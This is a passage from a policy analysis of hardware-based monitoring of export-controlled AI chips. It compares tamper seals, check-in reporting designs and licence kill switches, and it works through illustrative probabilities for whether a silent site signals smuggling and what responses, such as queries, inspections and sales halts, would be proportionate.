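Seals would help detect physical tampering. An enclosure that only shows whether someone has opened it is simpler than one that reacts, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Experts can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers it difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

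Logs are a slow way to detect smuggling, however. If inspectors come every six months, a chip that leaves the day after a visit will go unnoticed for almost half a year, and the average delay is three months. That is long enough for a buyer in China to train a large model. Unannounced visits would at least stop smugglers from planning to move chips right after an inspection.

A data-centre operator could limit what inspectors see by asking for its own staff to accompany them throughout, as representatives of the inspected country do in nuclear arms control. However, Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Similarly, reading logs at declared data centres will not reveal an undeclared one in another country, though it may show which chips are missing.

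### A chip that stops without check-ins

The last design works like an expiring licence, so it is a kill switch even if its maker calls it something else. Requiring security updates can have the same effect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a flexHEG might block its chip unless the owner installs new firmware every three months or so, which would give whoever signs the firmware power over the chip.

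Researchers have looked for ways to soften this. A chip without a current licence could fall back to a basic mode that always allowed small clusters or approved programs. Each licence could also require signatures from several governments, so that none could act alone, although this would help customers in countries outside the group very little.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more promising variant, in which the verifier has "visibility but not veto power". A few chips on the owner's side would issue the licences, and the verifier would watch all communication with them but could not refuse requests. This removes most of the objection to remote control, because no foreign party could stop the owner's chips by withholding permission. A saboteur could still stop them by destroying the chips that issue licences, so the owner would need backups in secure places.

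A chip could instead disable itself when someone opens its enclosure. In the flexHEG design, the tamper sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. An owner might accept this as a defence against thieves, but would have to trust the sensors. One proposed way to disable the chip is to discharge a large capacitor through it, so a faulty sensor could ruin a very expensive GPU.

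### What each design would reveal, and when

The objections leave most tamper signals available to someone. What varies is who receives them and who can keep them quiet.

| Design | Signals that survive | How soon they arrive | Who could suppress them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the owner only | All, but outsiders see none | Minutes to a day | The owner |
| Optional reports to the maker | Firmware, telemetry and rough location from owners who join | Minutes to a day | The owner, by leaving; the maker |
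| Compulsory reports to the maker | The same, plus missed check-ins | Minutes to a day | The maker, by ignoring them; a government, by banning the reports |
| Verifier in the host country | The same, in summary | About a day, if the host passes them on promptly | The host government |
| Jointly run verifier with open code | Those the partners agree to collect, including missed check-ins | About a day, plus any time spent on disputes | No partner alone, if each receives the results directly |
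| Signed logs read at inspections | Gaps in the log, changed firmware, broken seals | At the next visit, perhaps months later | The owner or host, by refusing entry |
| Chip that stops without check-ins | Missed licence renewals | When the licence runs out | The owner, only by giving up the use of the chip or defeating the lock |

An owner who could extract a chip's key could also forge reports in any of these designs, at least on today's GPUs. An enclosure could make that harder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes one that derives the chip's secret key from physical quirks of its walls, such as the electrical properties of a fine mesh. Cutting through the mesh would corrupt the key, so the chip could no longer sign valid reports and the verifier would stop receiving them. The paper also proposes that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal and that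 someone investigate any chip that misses one.

### How much silence is worth as evidence

That proposal works only if silence is unusual among honest owners. An illustrative example shows how much this matters. Imagine 10,000 sites with export-controlled chips, where smugglers have diverted the chips from 100 of them, or 1%. All 100 diverted sites are silent. The other 9,900 are honest, but some of them are silent too. The chance that a silent site is a diverted one is then:

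diverted silent sites ÷ (diverted silent sites + honest silent sites)

| Illustrative case | Honest silent sites | Calculation | Chance of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting is optional, and 20% of honest sites enrol | 80% of 9,900 = 7,920 | 100 ÷ (100 + 7,920) | About 1.2% |
| Reporting is compulsory, and 1% of honest sites are silent | 1% of 9,900 = 99 | 100 ÷ (100 + 99) | About 50% |
| Reporting is compulsory, but foreign bans raise honest silence to 15% | 15% of 9,900 = 1,485 | 100 ÷ (100 + 1,485) | About 6% |

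With optional reporting, silence is almost worthless as evidence of diversion. It raises an inspector's estimate of the chance that a site has been diverted from 1% to only 1.2%. Enrolment helps somewhat, because inspectors can rule out the 1,980 honest sites that report. But they would still have to visit 8,020 sites to be sure of finding all 100 diverted ones, compared with 199 under compulsory reporting.

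Foreign bans increase the number of silent sites to 1,585. The 6% chance that a silent site is diverted is an average, and a verifier that knew which countries had bans could make better estimates. For example, 15% of honest sites would be silent if 1,400 were in countries that banned reporting and 1% of the other 8,500 were silent. If smuggling were equally common everywhere, about 14 diverted sites would be in countries with bans and 86 would be elsewhere. A silent site in a country with a ban would still have only a 1% chance of being diverted, since every site there is silent. Elsewhere, the chance would remain about 50%.

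Smugglers could exploit this by setting up their shell companies in countries with bans, where silence attracts no attention. If all 100 did so, a silent site there would have about a 7% chance of being diverted, and silence anywhere else would always be a false alarm. A host-country verifier could help even a US government that did not fully trust it. If a government lifted its ban because of the verifier, honest sites there would start reporting again, and the smugglers' silence would be easier to spot.

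The example also assumes that every diverted site is silent. If half of the smugglers could forge their reports, the chance that a silent site was diverted would fall from 50% to about 34% (50 ÷ 149). The other 50 diverted sites would be among the 9,851 that seemed to report normally. Regular check-ins therefore justify inspecting a site less often, but not ending inspections.

### A hundred silent chips a day

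When chips report often, innocent failures to report add up quickly. If 100,000 chips check in daily and each has a 0.1% chance of failing to do so for an innocent reason, the verifier will see an average of 100 missed check-ins a day, or 36,500 a year, even if nobody diverts any chips.

Other kinds of monitoring have the same problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a GPU draws matches the work its owner has declared. It notes that the false-alarm rate determines how often alerts occur, so the verifier must allow for this when interpreting them. The verifier also needs real examples of hidden training to confirm that the monitor would catch it. The equivalent test for check-ins is easy, because a cooperative owner could unplug a few servers without warning to see whether anyone asked about them.

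A monitoring system could reduce false alarms by waiting until a chip has missed three daily check-ins in a row. If each check-in had a 0.001 chance of being missed and misses were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion. Among 100,000 chips, that would produce a false alarm about once in 27 years.

But misses are not independent, because a cut cable that disconnects a chip on Monday may still be broken on Wednesday. If a chip that misses one check-in has a 50% chance of missing the next, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025, so on an average day 25 chips will have missed their last three check-ins. That is 250,000 times as many as if misses were independent. Waiting for the third miss still reduces the number of alarms by three-quarters, but it gives a smuggler two more days.

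Waiting would also make silence stronger evidence of diversion in the earlier example. If the 1% of honest sites that were silent under compulsory reporting had the same 50% chance of missing each further check-in, about 25 would still be silent after three more. A site still silent by then would have about an 80% chance of being diverted (100 ÷ 125). Waiting would not help under a foreign ban, because honest sites would stay silent as long as the ban lasted.

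Outages also affect whole sites at once, so a verifier can have fewer incidents to ask about if it counts silent sites instead of silent chips. If the 100,000 chips were spread evenly over 100 sites and every miss came from a one-day outage at a whole site, the same 0.1% rate would mean one silent site about every ten days, or about 36 incidents a year instead of 36,500. The verifier still could not dismiss them, because a site whose servers had all been moved to China would look the same at first.

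If one chip goes silent while a thousand others keep reporting, it has probably broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, operators of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. The broken chips would never report again, so waiting for them to do so could not rule out smuggling. Owners would have to register each replacement and keep the dead chip, or a smuggler could claim that every missing GPU had failed.

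### Responses that the objections permit

None of the five objections rules out asking the owner what happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such requests first among responses to ambiguous evidence, and notes that arms-control treaties have benefited from permanent commissions for settling such doubts. For an AI chip, the verifier could also send a fresh nonce and ask the owner to return the chip's signed reply by a deadline. Most honest owners with a repaired cable could answer at once.

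An agreement or contract could treat a failure to answer as a breach, even if nobody could prove that the chip had moved. Baker and co-authors point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that a party refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation. A rule like this for chips would be fair only where the owner was allowed to answer, because a company in a country that banned reporting would have to break either the law or its contract.

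If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can look for the chip without entering the building. Avellar and Grunewald describe video tours in which the auditor tells staff where to point the camera and asks them to hold up a code, making it harder to pass off a recorded or AI-generated video as live. They also propose giving owners 24 to 48 hours' notice to send particular chips, identified by serial number, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. This suits silent chips because it works even if a chip is broken or has no internet connection. Some governments would dislike local companies delivering hardware to an American embassy, but a national agency could receive it instead, with an American official present.

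The next step is an inspection, which is compatible with the objections if the host government agrees, because it involves no hidden function and no control over the chip. An inspection is more intrusive than a query, so it should follow a failed query and not every instance of a chip going silent. The visit is easily worth making if the chance of diversion is 50%, but at 6% inspectors would find no diversion about 15 times out of 16, and many hosts would soon lose patience with them.

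A halt to sales is harsher, but Nvidia could impose one without breaking its promise not to build kill switches. Silence alone is too weak a reason for a permanent halt, because half of the customers it hit would be honest even in the favourable case, and 94% would be if foreign bans were common. A short pause in new deliveries during an investigation is easier to defend. A full halt makes sense when the owner refuses an inspection or cannot produce the chips. Baker and co-authors also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a cheat can't excuse a long series of small lapses one by one. For chip sales, that could mean smaller orders or slower approvals. The inspection matters more than the penalty, since a smuggler may not plan to buy again.

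Some proposals go further and have the verifier demand that the owner switch off a suspect data centre during an investigation. States might accept this under a treaty on very dangerous AI, with the owner's staff turning off the power. A shutdown would be out of proportion to a few missing check-ins under an export rule.

The objections clearly rule out only one response, which is disabling the chips remotely. Doing so would also undermine the monitoring, because more governments would have good reason to ban the reports. Many honest sites would then stop reporting, and a missed check-in would become weaker evidence of tampering, moving from the 50% case towards the 6% case.
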